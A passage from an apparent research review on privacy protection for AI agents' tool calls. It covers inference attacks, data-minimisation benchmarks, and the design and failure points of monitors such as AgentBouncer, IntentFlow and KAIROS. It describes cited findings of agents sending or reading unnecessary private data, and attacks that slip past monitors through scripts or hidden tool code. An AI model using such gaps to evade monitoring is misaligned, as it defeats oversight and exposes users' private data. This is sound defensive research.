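AirGapAgent shows how to do that. Ordinary code can ensure that the second model never receives a withheld item, and people can verify this code even though they cannot verify the minimiser's choices. Developers can estimate how often the minimiser is wrong only by testing it, and the tests need agreed right answers. PrivacyAlign's annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time on whether a response leaked information.

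### Norms and their substitutes

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object instead that most of this work misapplies contextual integrity. The theory is about whether a flow of information is appropriate, not how small it is, and its norms come from an established social setting such as healthcare or education. If a new technology breaks a norm, applying the theory means examining who gains and who loses, and whether the change serves that setting's purposes.

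They reviewed nine works on language models, including AirGapAgent, and found that none applies the whole theory. AirGapAgent uses the theory's five parameters but treats privacy as data minimisation and replaces social norms with a directive such as "share minimal information with third parties". Others substitute laws or surveys for norms. A law can permit what a norm forbids, such as photographing a stranger on a train. Surveys record preferences, and patients might prefer their doctors to keep an infection secret even where public health requires a report. The same criticism would apply to PrivacyAlign's annotators and to Wu and colleagues' participants.

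Bagdasarian and colleagues had acknowledged that they were leaving norms aside because defining them is an open problem. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the existing work is not obsolete, and that developers can borrow parts of the theory if they do not claim to protect privacy as the theory defines it. Data minimisation, described as only that, may be enough for Ana, who wants a booking company to learn less about her.

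Sharing only what a task requires would not be enough if the task itself were inappropriate. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tell the team why a colleague is on leave. The task requires the colleague's diagnosis, so a minimiser that shares whatever the goal calls for would release it. To withhold it, the system would have to judge what managers may tell a team about someone's health.

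## The case that permitted calls still reveal too much

Even if a monitor limited every tool call to data that the task needs and the recipient may have, a sceptic could object that the recipient can learn more than the call contains. Once the data is sent, a monitor on the user's side cannot stop the recipient from drawing conclusions from it, combining it with data from earlier calls, and keeping or sharing the result.

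### What necessary data imply

Even Antignac and colleagues' best minimiser does not limit how much a program's legitimate output reveals. PFirewall had a similar problem in the test office, where the few motion events it let through still revealed a lot to an attacker.

Take an invented case in which a user asks an agent for a step-free route across a city. The route planner has to know that the route must be step-free, so no minimiser can remove that. Suppose that 2% of the planner's users have difficulty walking, and that 60% of them ask for step-free routes, as do 3% of everyone else (parents with prams, for instance). Let *D* mean that a user has difficulty walking, and *s* that the user asks for a step-free route. By Bayes' rule:

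P(*D* | *s*) = (0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.29

A single necessary field has raised the probability from 2% to 29%. If a later call gives an independent clue of equal strength, such as a taxi booking for a 300-metre journey, the probability rises to 89%.

Both calls would pass if the monitor checked each one separately. A monitor could keep a record of what each recipient already has, as GAAP does, and take earlier calls into account before allowing the next. But the record would not include what the recipient had collected elsewhere, and blocking the second call would leave the user without a taxi.

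### Guessing a profile from tool calls

PrivacyTrace, the benchmark in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measures how well an observer can make such guesses. It uses 1,000 invented people, generated to match population statistics for 26 countries. Each has 13 characteristics, such as occupation, religion and physical condition, and four identifiers: a name, an email address, a phone number and a government ID number.

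For each person, a language model with access to the person's full profile wrote one task each for travel, health, shopping and career learning. It left identifiers and unrelated sensitive facts out of the tasks. Another model then played the person in a conversation with an agent, which carried out the task with real MCP tools from 25 servers. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 tool calls.

The attacker was also a language model. It received the tool calls but not the conversation, and had to guess all 17 attributes. For comparison, the same model also guessed them without seeing any calls.

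| What the attacker sees | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| One server's calls | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in one person's four tasks | 32.77% |

A vendor sees only the calls to its own server, while a gateway or platform that handles all of an agent's traffic can see every call. The rows of the table average over different sets of cases, so the researchers also compared the first three conditions on the same set, where the rates were 17.95% by guessing, 24.24% with one server's calls and 27.33% with the whole task. One server's calls therefore provided about two-thirds of the whole task's gain over guessing, so dividing a task among several vendors would give the user only limited protection.

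Linking a person's tasks helped the attacker more. A gateway is best placed to link them, and it is also a natural place for an organisation to put a filter.

The most revealing servers offered geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates), flight search, web search, weather and time, none of which sounds especially private. Shopping tasks revealed more than health tasks, with 31.9% of guesses correct compared with 23.3%. The researchers think the difference reflects the specific places, products and budgets that each kind of task exposes. The attack cost about one cent per task with the cheapest of the four models they tried. The most expensive model cost over 20 times as much and was less than two percentage points more accurate.

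The researchers then varied which parts of the calls the attacker could see. When the attacker saw only the tools' names, their descriptions and the order of the calls, it was right 14.53% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the arguments raised this to 27.71%, and adding the results instead raised it to 24.54%. With both, the rate was 26.25%, slightly lower than with the arguments but without the results. The results may have misled the attacker because they often include options irrelevant to the user, such as hotels the user would never choose.

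This finding is partly encouraging for supporters of a monitor, because the arguments are the part of a call that it can edit. The monitor cannot hide a tool's results from the server that produced them, although better-chosen arguments might make those results less revealing.

### A modest gain and a missing test

The calls from one task raised the attacker's accuracy by about eight percentage points, but the attacker still got nearly three-quarters of the attributes wrong. Only 35 of its 16,000 guesses at identifiers were right (34 names and one phone number).

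The low number of identifiers is only weak reassurance, because the tasks contained none and the agent seldom had one to send. Including identifiers also lowers the averages. If the attacker almost always failed to infer them in the other conditions too, its success rate on the 13 characteristics was about 24% by guessing, 34% with the calls from one task and 43% with the calls from four.

Some correct guesses, however, required little personal evidence. The attacker got citizenship right 58% of the time and religion 50% of the time. Because the profiles follow national populations, always answering "China" would get citizenship right for roughly a quarter of them. And anyone who works out from a flight search that a user lives in Poland can guess the user's religion without another clue.

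The researchers tested this kind of reasoning by splitting the attack into two steps. The attacker first picked the attributes that it thought the calls supported, about one in six, and got about 46% of them right. It then guessed the rest using only its picks, not the calls, and got 21.8% right, compared with 18.5% for guessing with no information. So one inferred fact helps reveal others, but the attacker was wrong more often than right even on the attributes it had picked. An advertiser could use guesses like these, but an insurer that relied on them would misjudge many people.

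PrivacyTrace omits the most important test, because none of its calls went through a minimising monitor first. The agent may have sent unnecessary data, as agents did in AgentCIScope and AgentRaft, and the model playing the user had the whole profile and may have revealed some of it without being asked. The eight-point gain therefore doesn't separate the effect of data that a filter would remove from the effect of data that the tasks required.

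To separate the two, someone would have to repeat the attack on the same tasks with a filter in place. If the success rate fell back to around 18%, the sceptic's objection would matter little in practice. If it stayed near 26%, filtering would mainly prevent explicit disclosures and do little to stop inference. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* suggests three defences, which are obscuring queries, exposing less of each call and keeping sessions separate, but tests none of them.

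### What encrypted traffic gives away

Some observers, such as an internet provider or an employer monitoring its network, see only encrypted traffic and not a tool call's arguments, so rewriting the arguments may not change what they can learn.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what an observer can learn from only the size and timing of the data passing between a user and an agent. Searching the web, generating an image and running code each produce a different traffic pattern. The paper's system, AgentPrint, distinguished five kinds of activity with 94% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents someone was using, with an F1-score of 0.866 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false identifications.

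People in different jobs tend to use different agents, so Zhang and colleagues then guessed which of 12 occupational categories each user belonged to. For simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Across all occupations, the figure was 58.9%. When they guessed from the agent preferences of 49 real people, it was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right category 25% of the time, though always guessing the three most common categories might do better.

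Accuracy rose with the number of different agents a person used. Someone who uses one general assistant for everything would probably reveal less this way.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on the user's own computer, which people may choose for privacy. A network observer can see which websites the agent contacts, but not the pages or search terms. In these tests, an agent contacted about 65 to 144 domains on average, depending on the set of questions, which the paper contrasts with people's more sporadic browsing.

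A language model then tried to reconstruct the user's question from the list of domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the original's purpose and 0.735 for calling for the same kind of source. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering "over 73%" of that knowledge, but these are average similarity scores for 20 questions, not the share of questions the attacker recovered. An attacker who saw only 2% of the domains still scored 0.345 for purpose, so a fairly poor guess scores well above zero.

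Jeong and colleagues also simulated a week of research by invented people with 32 traits each. After three sessions, the attacker had usually inferred between six and ten traits with a similarity score above 0.7. After seven, it had usually inferred 12 to 14, and as many as 19 for some people. The researchers had worked five of each person's traits into the questions. Some of the best-inferred traits, such as health insurance and veteran status, are easy to guess because most people would give the same answer. The increase between three and seven sessions is better evidence of leakage, because those guesses would be just as easy after three sessions as after seven.

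The same study suggests that a monitor on the user's side could reduce this kind of inference by limiting how many sites an agent contacts, without editing any messages. When the agent used only a tenth of the domains, the attacker's score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while the quality of the agent's reports hardly changed, at 8.54 compared with 8.55 for all the domains.

Running decoy questions alongside the real one had a similar effect, but it added traffic and did little to hide traits unrelated to work. Jeong and colleagues consider virtual private networks (VPNs) and anonymity systems the only robust protection, though they list VPN providers among the possible observers.

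### After the data arrive

A tool's vendor, like Saltzer and Schroeder's tax adviser, is beyond the user's control once it has the data. The vendor decides which fields to request, how long to keep the answers, and whether to link them to other records.

The platform that runs the agent can make calls easier to link. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app that a user connects may receive relevant parts of the conversation, along with the user's IP address, device information and approximate location. If the user has turned on ChatGPT's memory, the app may also receive relevant memories. The app's provider handles this data under its own terms. A vendor that receives the same IP address with several calls may be able to link them, even if every argument is minimal.

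OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set conditions for the tools that receive agents' calls, specifically plugins in the ChatGPT Directory, including those built on MCP. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, gives guidance to organisations whose agents make such calls.

| | OpenAI's rules for plugin developers | AEPD's advice to organisations |
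|---|---|---|
| Fields | Request the minimum; no "just in case" fields or full chat histories | Use rigid formats for arguments and filter data on the way to third parties |
| Retention | State the retention periods in a privacy policy and follow it | Set strict periods for each component; avoid logging content in shared components |
| Linking | No profiling from query patterns unless disclosed, narrow and under the user's control | Give outside services one-time tokens in place of a user's identity |
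| Who checks | OpenAI, which reviews submissions and can remove plugins | The organisation, which must be able to show regulators that it complies |

OpenAI strictly limits the fields that plugins can include. Plugins may not collect protected health information, so a clinic's booking plugin probably could not ask about Ana's knee. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask for a city or coordinates in a tool's schema, and to get the location through a channel that the client controls. The Model Context Protocol's example weather tool, which requires a location, would not follow this advice. Such rules address the needless filling-in of optional fields that *SilentProbe* found. OpenAI can also check compliance fairly easily, because reviewers can read the schema.

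Retention and linking are much harder to check from outside. OpenAI requires a vendor to publish its retention periods but sets no maximum. OpenAI verifies developers' identities and can remove a plugin that breaks the rules, but the guidelines do not provide for inspecting a vendor's databases.

Labels on tools could give a monitor some of the missing information. OpenAI already requires three MCP annotations for each tool, which indicate whether it only reads data, whether it can do something destructive, and whether it deals with public or open-ended destinations. None covers how long the vendor keeps data or whom it shares it with. If a label did, a monitor could refuse to call any vendor that keeps data longer than the user allows. But the vendor would write the label and the monitor could not verify it, so someone with access to the vendor's systems would still have to audit the vendor's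 practices.

The AEPD's guidance supports the idea of a monitor. It describes tool calls as partial outputs that users may not notice, and suggests that small language models could help filter the data in transit. It also warns that information can be inferred from metadata, response times and system behaviour even when nothing has explicitly leaked.

One-time tokens are its most direct answer to PrivacyTrace's strongest result, because an attacker can combine four tasks only if they know the tasks belong to the same person. Tokens won't help much when the service needs a name, as Ana's clinic does, or when the details of the request are enough to identify someone.

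A recipient's legal role partly determines what it may do with the data. In the AEPD's analysis, a service that handles personal data for an organisation's purposes is a "processor", while an insurer that receives data for its own purposes is a "controller" with its own duties. The organisation must document each data flow and each recipient's role. Before choosing a service, it should look at the contract, the retention periods and the alternatives.

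The AEPD sees no data-protection relationship if an agent sends no personal information and the service cannot link the request to a user. PrivacyTrace partly supports this view, because the attacker rarely identified anyone. But an account or an IP address could identify the user even when the calls do not, and so link a known person to the inferred religion or illness.

Using an agent does not always increase disclosure. The AEPD points out that an agent that consults the same services as an office's travel administrator processes the same data, and might expose less if those services can no longer track the employee with cookies. PrivacyTrace does not compare agents with people doing the tasks themselves, so it cannot show how much of the risk comes from using an agent.

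The AEPD's guidance for organisations does not cover private use at home. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the authority advises individuals to set clear limits, give agents no permanent authorisations, and review the agents' memory and history. Users are left to do the checking, and they can review what their own agent has stored but not what a vendor has kept.

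Other regulators have begun to address agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a law firm's overview, lists documents that the Turkish, British, EU and Spanish authorities published between November 2025 and March 2026. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report by the British regulator, the ICO, says that existing data-protection law applies to agents and that the ICO will set out its expectations in a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

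Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, reports in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. After the Commission intervened, the companies committed not to. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments, and take further action if necessary.

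The statement covers training by supervised companies, not what a clinic's booking server does with a note. But a monitor that checks outgoing tool calls could not have imposed this limit, because the user had already given the agent access to the messages. The limit also protects people who have no say in how the agent works, such as a friend who writes to the user without knowing that the agent reads the inbox.

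## Whether the necessary data can be worked out for an open-ended request

A monitor has to identify the necessary data before it can withhold the rest. minTAP could do this from the user's rule. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* calls the equivalent task for a request in ordinary language the "semantic boundary problem". Supporters of the different approaches disagree about who or what can solve it. Those who favour filtering each call think a program can estimate which data are necessary from the request and the tool's schema. Those who favour tracking data mostly leave the problem to whoever writes the policies, and those who favour judging by context think a language model or the user has to decide each time.

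### The definition without a fixed program

Antignac and colleagues require a minimiser to leave the receiving program's result unchanged. To apply this to an agent, one first has to decide which program counts as the receiver. It could be the tool that receives the call, but building a minimiser requires the program's source code, which vendors rarely publish. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) shows that a program can be monitored without access to its code, but this kind of check can only detect unnecessary data. In the salary example, if 7,000 and 8,000 lead to the same answer, the employer has received more than it needed. Failing to find such a pair doesn't prove that every detail was necessary.

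Alternatively, the program could be the whole run, including the agent's language model and every tool it calls. LazyTAP can run a rule that chains calls to look up the user's next meeting, search for parking nearby and start the navigation, because the code allows only three possible runs. But an agent chooses each call after reading the previous result, and it may choose differently if it starts again with the same data. Two runs might find two equally good clinics, so there is no single correct result for the minimiser to preserve.

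One solution is to require a good enough result instead of an identical one. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, do this for messages that people send to chatbots. Their program can keep, generalise or remove each sensitive item in a message *x*. Let *a* be the list of these choices, τ(*x*; *a*) the edited message, *F* the chatbot and *R* a step that puts the original details back into its reply. The program looks for the choices that solve:

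maximise Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(*R*(*F*(τ(*x*; *a*)))) ≥ γ

It hides as much as possible while keeping the usefulness of the reply at or above a threshold γ. The necessary data then depend on how good a reply the user wants and which model receives the message.

The second dependence was large. Zhou and colleagues started with the most heavily edited version of each message and restored details one step at a time until another model judged the reply acceptable. The table shows what happened to the sensitive items in open-ended messages for four of the nine models.

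| Receiving model | Removed | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Most of the personal details were unnecessary for GPT-5 but necessary for the smallest model. A filter that uses only the request therefore can't determine the minimum data the model needs.

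The proportion that an agent could remove from a tool call is probably lower, because a clinic directory can't search for a placeholder, whereas a program can put Ana's name back into a chatbot's reply. The method also can't protect a live message, because it compares each reply with the reply to the full message, so the recipient must see the full message first. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict the minimum without a search, the models mostly revealed more than necessary, often by generalising details they could have removed. Some predictions hid more than the search had and still produced an acceptable reply, so the search doesn't always find the minimum either.

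### One request and three calls

Suppose Ana asks her agent to find a clinic near home that treats hepatitis C and takes her insurance. The agent searches a clinic directory, checks the results against her insurer's list of covered clinics, and asks a map service how far away they are. One reasonable assessment of what each recipient needs is:

| Value | Clinic directory | Insurer's lookup | Map service |
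|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Exactly | Not needed | Not needed |
| Home address | Coarsely (her district) | Not needed | Coarsely (a nearby station) |
| Insurance plan | Not needed | Exactly | Not needed |
| Name and membership number | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The clinics that the directory found | Not needed | Exactly | Exactly |

No one could have filled in the last row when Ana typed her request, because the agent did not yet have the list of clinics. The list is also sensitive. If every clinic on it specialises in liver disease, the insurer can guess why she is asking, even though the agent never mentions hepatitis.

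Instead of sending the directory's results to the insurer, the agent could ask the insurer for every covered clinic in Ana's district and compare the two lists on her own computer. If the directory let the agent download all its local entries, the directory wouldn't need to know her condition either. The necessary data therefore depend on how the agent does the task, and the most private method may be slow or unavailable.

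How precisely the map service needs Ana's location depends on where the clinics are. Suppose the station is *r* kilometres from her home by road. Ignoring one-way streets, a clinic's distance from her home differs from its distance from the station by at most *r*. If the two clinics closest to the station are *d*₁ and *d*₂ kilometres from it, the first is certainly the closest to her home as well when:

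*d*₂ − *d*₁ > 2*r*

If the station is 1 kilometre from her home and the clinics are 2 and 6 kilometres from the station, the agent never has to reveal her address. If the clinics are 2 and 3.5 kilometres from the station, the agent may have to send a more precise location or accept some uncertainty. It can't know which case applies until the services have answered.

### When the sensitive detail is the query

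Ana's condition, hepatitis C, is the most sensitive item in the request and also the one most needed for the directory search. Under Antignac and colleagues' definition, a minimiser could merge hepatitis C only with conditions for which the directory returns the same clinics, perhaps hepatitis B. They prove that a best minimiser reveals nothing beyond the program's legitimate output, but that doesn't help much here because the output, a list of hepatitis clinics, already indicates what kind of condition Ana has.

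The agent could search for "liver disease" instead and check each clinic's website for hepatitis C. This would reveal less to the directory, but it would take more work and show each clinic that someone had visited its page. ToolMinimize's failures on map tasks came from the same conflict, since it removed the address the user had asked about. Such cases are not rare in its benchmark. According to *ToolMinimize*, the researchers labeled only about 62% of the sensitive data in an average scenario as unnecessary, so even a perfect filter would have to send the other 38%.

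### How much of a policy the request contains

A user may specify more about where data should go than about what to send. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) introduces IntentFlow, a monitor that turns each request into an "intent contract" listing what the user authorised, such as the action, the recipient, the file path and the endpoint (the address of the service to query). IntentFlow compares each tool call with the contract and checks where the values in the call came from.

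The paper, like *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), separates arguments that set a call's recipient or target from arguments that carry content. If a user says "Send the Q3 summary to my manager" and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory, a provenance check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. IntentFlow blocks it because the user authorised only the manager.

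In the main test, 200 attacks each tried to change one argument. Of these, 50.5% succeeded against provenance checks alone and 12.0% against the full system. About half of the remaining attacks would have succeeded without the full system's checks on database queries, so the contracts don't account for the whole improvement. The table shows which attacks got past the full system.

| Argument that the attack changed | Attacks | Successful |
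|---|---|---|
| Recipient, participant, file path, endpoint or attachment | 134 | 0 |
| Database query | 34 | 0 |
| Event date | 8 | 0 |
| Email subject, event description or file content | 24 | 24 |

IntentFlow is designed to let content fields take text from documents, so the result in the last row doesn't show that controlling content is impossible. The researchers' decision to leave content out is understandable. Ana's request to book physiotherapy on Tuesday names a service and a day, which a program can compare with the call, but it doesn't specify which sentences belong in the notes.

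Even the destination isn't always clear from the request. In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests, IntentFlow allowed only 14, because it blocked any endpoint it could not match to the request. Asking the user raised this to 28, but the test assumed that users always answer correctly. The main results also rely on correct contracts and hand-written lists of which arguments control the destination. When the researchers had a program infer those arguments for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of them.

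### When people define the need in advance

People can often agree on which data a task needs if someone has laid out its steps. *ToolPrivacyBench* contains 2,150 tasks, of which 1,150 are invented business workflows and the rest come from existing benchmarks. For each task, a grid records which private facts each tool needs. In a healthcare example, the registration and prescription tools may receive a patient's symptom, but the payment tool may not.

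Two people independently relabelled a sample of almost 22,000 pairs of facts and tools, and agreed on 93.1% of them. That is higher than the 78% agreement among PrivacyAlign's annotators, who judged whether whole responses leaked information. But the researchers had removed cases with unclear boundaries, and the labelling rules required withholding data in doubtful cases. Agreement would probably be lower for a random selection of real requests.

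The nine agents in the benchmark did not see the grids. In the invented workflows, they scored 92 to 98 out of 100 for completing the tasks, and sent tools 17% to 29% of the facts those tools should not have received. The rate was 51% for tickets, which staff use to pass on work. Over 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact.

An agent running GPT-5.5 handled a patient's registration and treatment record mostly correctly, but then put the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and the last digits of the payment card into a handover summary. The team receiving it needed only the status, priority and next steps. A person could have written a rule limiting the summary to those three items before the patient arrived, because every outpatient visit ends with the same kind of handover.

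*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimum data an agent needs to read, rather than the minimum it needs to send. An item belongs to the minimum only if removing it would prevent the agent from completing the task correctly, and a task can have several valid minimums. In one case, a scholarship committee needs a report that exists as a Word document and as a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet also mentions psychiatric treatment, so an agent that opens it reads more than the minimum.

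Across 1,182 cases, ten agents read data beyond the minimum needed between 6.8% and 52.0% of the time. A privacy instruction reduced the rate for all five models the researchers tried it on, but by less than half each time. Agents that completed more tasks generally read more unnecessary data. All ten models are at least a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

These results show that agents often exceed a minimum that people have defined. But the researchers built every case to have a narrow route that was sufficient, so we can't conclude that people could define a minimum for any request. For real workplaces, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the owner of a workflow set the limits with a privacy reviewer or another expert, instead of leaving them to the agent. A hospital could do this for patient registration, but Ana has no privacy reviewer for a search she will do once.

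### Requests that resemble device rules

The requests most like PFirewall's rules are repeated tasks with typed fields, such as filing an expense claim, renewing a prescription or checking tomorrow's weather. ToolPrivacyBench's invented workflows average about 70 pairs of facts and tools each. Labelling 70 pairs makes sense for a process that a company runs thousands of times, but it would take Ana longer than finding a clinic herself.

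Repeated tasks also give a model examples to learn from. *Minim* (2026) presents a system that scores how sensitive each element of a web page is and how necessary it is for the current task. Its training and test data cover 27 types of task on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages. A request unlike any of these would be a much harder test of the system.

Searches are less like device rules because the query itself often contains the private fact, and small changes in wording can change the results. Limiting the data is easier for a weather search, which needs only a city, than for a search about a rare disease, which has to name the disease or something close to it.

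Messages are harder still, because the recipient is usually a person and any sentence could be useful to them. Ana's physiotherapist could treat her without knowing how she injured her knee, but knowing might improve the treatment. The detail is therefore unnecessary under the strict test in PrivacyPeek, but may be necessary under a test based on the quality of the result.

In a negotiation, how much to disclose is partly a choice. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an airline to waive a flight-change fee. Mentioning a death in the family might improve the odds from one in five to one in two. Analyzing the request can't determine whether that improvement is worth the disclosure, because the answer depends on how the user feels about the airline knowing. A monitor could estimate the benefit, but the user would have to make the decision or set a rule for such cases.

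### Sending little and releasing more when needed

An agent could also avoid predicting the minimum by starting with very little data and releasing more only if the tool can't proceed. LazyTAP works this way for automation rules. For agents, AirGapAgent lets the recipient ask for a withheld item and can pass the request to the user, and Fu and Fu's ArguShield holds back uncertain values until the user approves them.

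This suits Ana's clinic search quite well. The agent can start by sending only her district and the station, then send a more precise location if it can't tell which of two clinics is nearer. It can also check on her own computer that the chosen clinic treats hepatitis C and is on the insurer's list. Neither check requires comparing the result with a run in which every service received all the data.

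The approach is less reliable when the agent can't tell that it has sent too little. A tool returns an error if a required field is missing, but a search engine given a vague query just returns worse results. An agent that searches the directory for "liver disease" may never find out that the best clinic is listed under "hepatitis C" instead. The recipient of an incomplete message may also act on it before the agent can send a second one.

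Agents also differ from LazyTAP in who requests the data. In LazyTAP, Ahmadpanah and colleagues could rely on the user's own code to request an attribute. With an agent, the request comes from the vendor, which may want more than the task requires. For example, a clinic's form may return an error when the date of birth is missing, even if the search doesn't need it. Sending data only on demand would reduce over-disclosure by overeager agents, but someone would still have to judge each demand to protect users from overeager vendors.

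### A test that could settle the question

*PRISM* (2026) suggests how to measure necessity without asking anyone's opinion. It defines a tool's necessity as the drop in the probability of completing a task when the agent loses access to that tool. Its simulated environment resets before each run, so the two conditions differ only in the available tools. The same definition would work for a value *v* in a tool call:

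*N*(*v*) = P(success | *v* sent) − P(success | *v* withheld)

The experiment would have to avoid two errors. If either of two values is enough, such as Ana's postcode or the name of her station, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary. *DetourBench* (2026), which deletes steps from the shortest route through a task, found substitutes for five of 314 steps. *DetourBench* also notes that a step can be necessary even if the content found there doesn't matter. Similarly, a form may reject an empty notes field but accept any text, so deleting a note could make its content look necessary. The experiment should therefore try neutral replacements as well as deletions.

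It would also need many runs because an agent's results vary from run to run. A researcher would need about 140 runs with the value and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 95% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing seven values separately would take over 1,100 runs for one request, even if every test reused the same 140 runs in which the agent sent everything. That is feasible for a benchmark or a common workflow, but not each time someone asks for a clinic.

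A monitor would then have to predict the measured minimum before each call, using only the request, the schema and the earlier results. The test requests should come from ordinary use, including searches, messages and negotiations, and should be new to the monitor's designers. If the monitor withheld most of the unnecessary values while tasks succeeded about as often as before, the necessary data would be predictable enough for filtering. If it did this only for typed, repeated tasks, developers should limit automatic filtering to those and let users decide what to send for the rest. If different agents and recipients needed very different data for the same request, as the chatbots did in Zhou and colleagues' tests, no general monitor could work from the request and schema alone.

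## Whether the monitor sees and recognises every flow

Even with an exact list of the data Ana's clinic needs, a monitor could hold back the rest only if all her data passed through it in a form it recognised. PFirewall could handle only about three-quarters of popular smart-home devices. Full coverage is harder with agents because some of their tools are general-purpose, such as a web browser or a shell, which runs any command the agent writes.

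### What a check on tool calls misses

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. A monitor on tool calls defines sending by the list of declared tools. This definition is good for a narrow tool like Ana's booking form. But a shell call may contain only the name of a script that the agent wrote earlier, and the monitor does not see what the script sends.

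*Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a certain data file and has not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, a policy can express that rule. If the agent has only a shell, each event is a string of commands, and the policy can only approximate the rule.

Code inside a tool is hidden too. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested coding agents with a tool that checked a software patch, as described, but also silently deleted a system file. Neither the call nor the result looked suspicious. A defence that compares each call with a plan stopped none of the 85 attacks that used such tools. Another defence, which uses a language model to classify each call, stopped 87% of them. But it also refused about seven in ten harmless calls, and with it in place the agent completed only 1% of its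 tasks when there was no attack.

### Monitoring system calls

AgentBouncer works one level lower. To open a file, start a program or connect to a network, any software has to make a request, known as a system call, to the operating system. AgentBouncer intercepts these requests before the operating system acts on them, whichever tool or script made them. A list of 60 patterns allows routine requests. A language model judges whether the others are safe and needed for the task, and AgentBouncer reuses the model's decisions for the rest of the run. An average task produced about 28,000 requests, of which the model judged fewer than eight.

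System calls give much less information than tool calls about what an agent is doing. A request to connect to a network shows only a numerical address and a port, so downloading a software package looks the same as sending a customer file to a stranger. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer therefore sends network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and gives the model the web address and the content. In 100 network attacks, AgentBouncer classified the attacker's connection as safe twice, compared with 32 times for a system without this information. AgentBouncer still has a similar gap for files, because the model is given the location a program is trying to write to but not the content.

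AgentBouncer cut the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.4% to 10.6%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer, compared with 71.5% when nothing supervised it. With AgentBouncer, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost a third of a cent more.

When the researchers removed the language model and refused everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks, mainly because it could not save changes to the code. The list was not written specifically for those tasks. Joos and Pradel think a fixed policy may be enough when tasks follow a known pattern, as a household's automations do.

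### Monitoring everything that enters or leaves

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent, its tools and any scripts it writes inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with three connections to the outside: the user's working folder, the network and the user's terminal. The monitor sits on these connections and guarantees that every effect on the outside passes through it, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect it refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, provided there are no other connections and the monitor and the computer running it are sound.

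The policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and which recipients may receive that data. If the policy can't approve an effect, Kairos can hold it while the agent continues, and a second language model or a person decides later whether to allow it.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. The agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when Kairos refused everything the policy could not approve. The language model's decisions used 17.7% more tokens (the units of text that models process) in runs without an attack.

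We can learn little from these results about how well Kairos handles lost meaning. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so nothing crosses a real boundary. The researchers wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event, and their policy specified which argument of each tool named the destination. In real use, the monitor would see file operations and network requests, but not tool names or the roles of arguments. Hempel and colleagues tested the real boundary only for speed. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request.

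| Where the monitor sits | What it sees | What it misses | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (Progent) | Tool names and arguments | Scripts and code inside tools | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| Tool calls (CaMeL) | The same, plus the source of each value | The same | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| System calls (AgentBouncer) | Files, programs and, through a proxy, web requests | The content of files being written | 99.4% → 10.6% | 71.5% → 72.9% |
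| All connections (Kairos) | Files in the working folder and web requests | Tool names and roles of arguments | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

The rates in the AgentBouncer row are not comparable with the others because they come from a different benchmark, in which many attacks take place inside a tool or script. Overhead at the tool-call level varies widely. CaMeL reports using about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent, while ToolMinimize's simple filter adds almost no delay.

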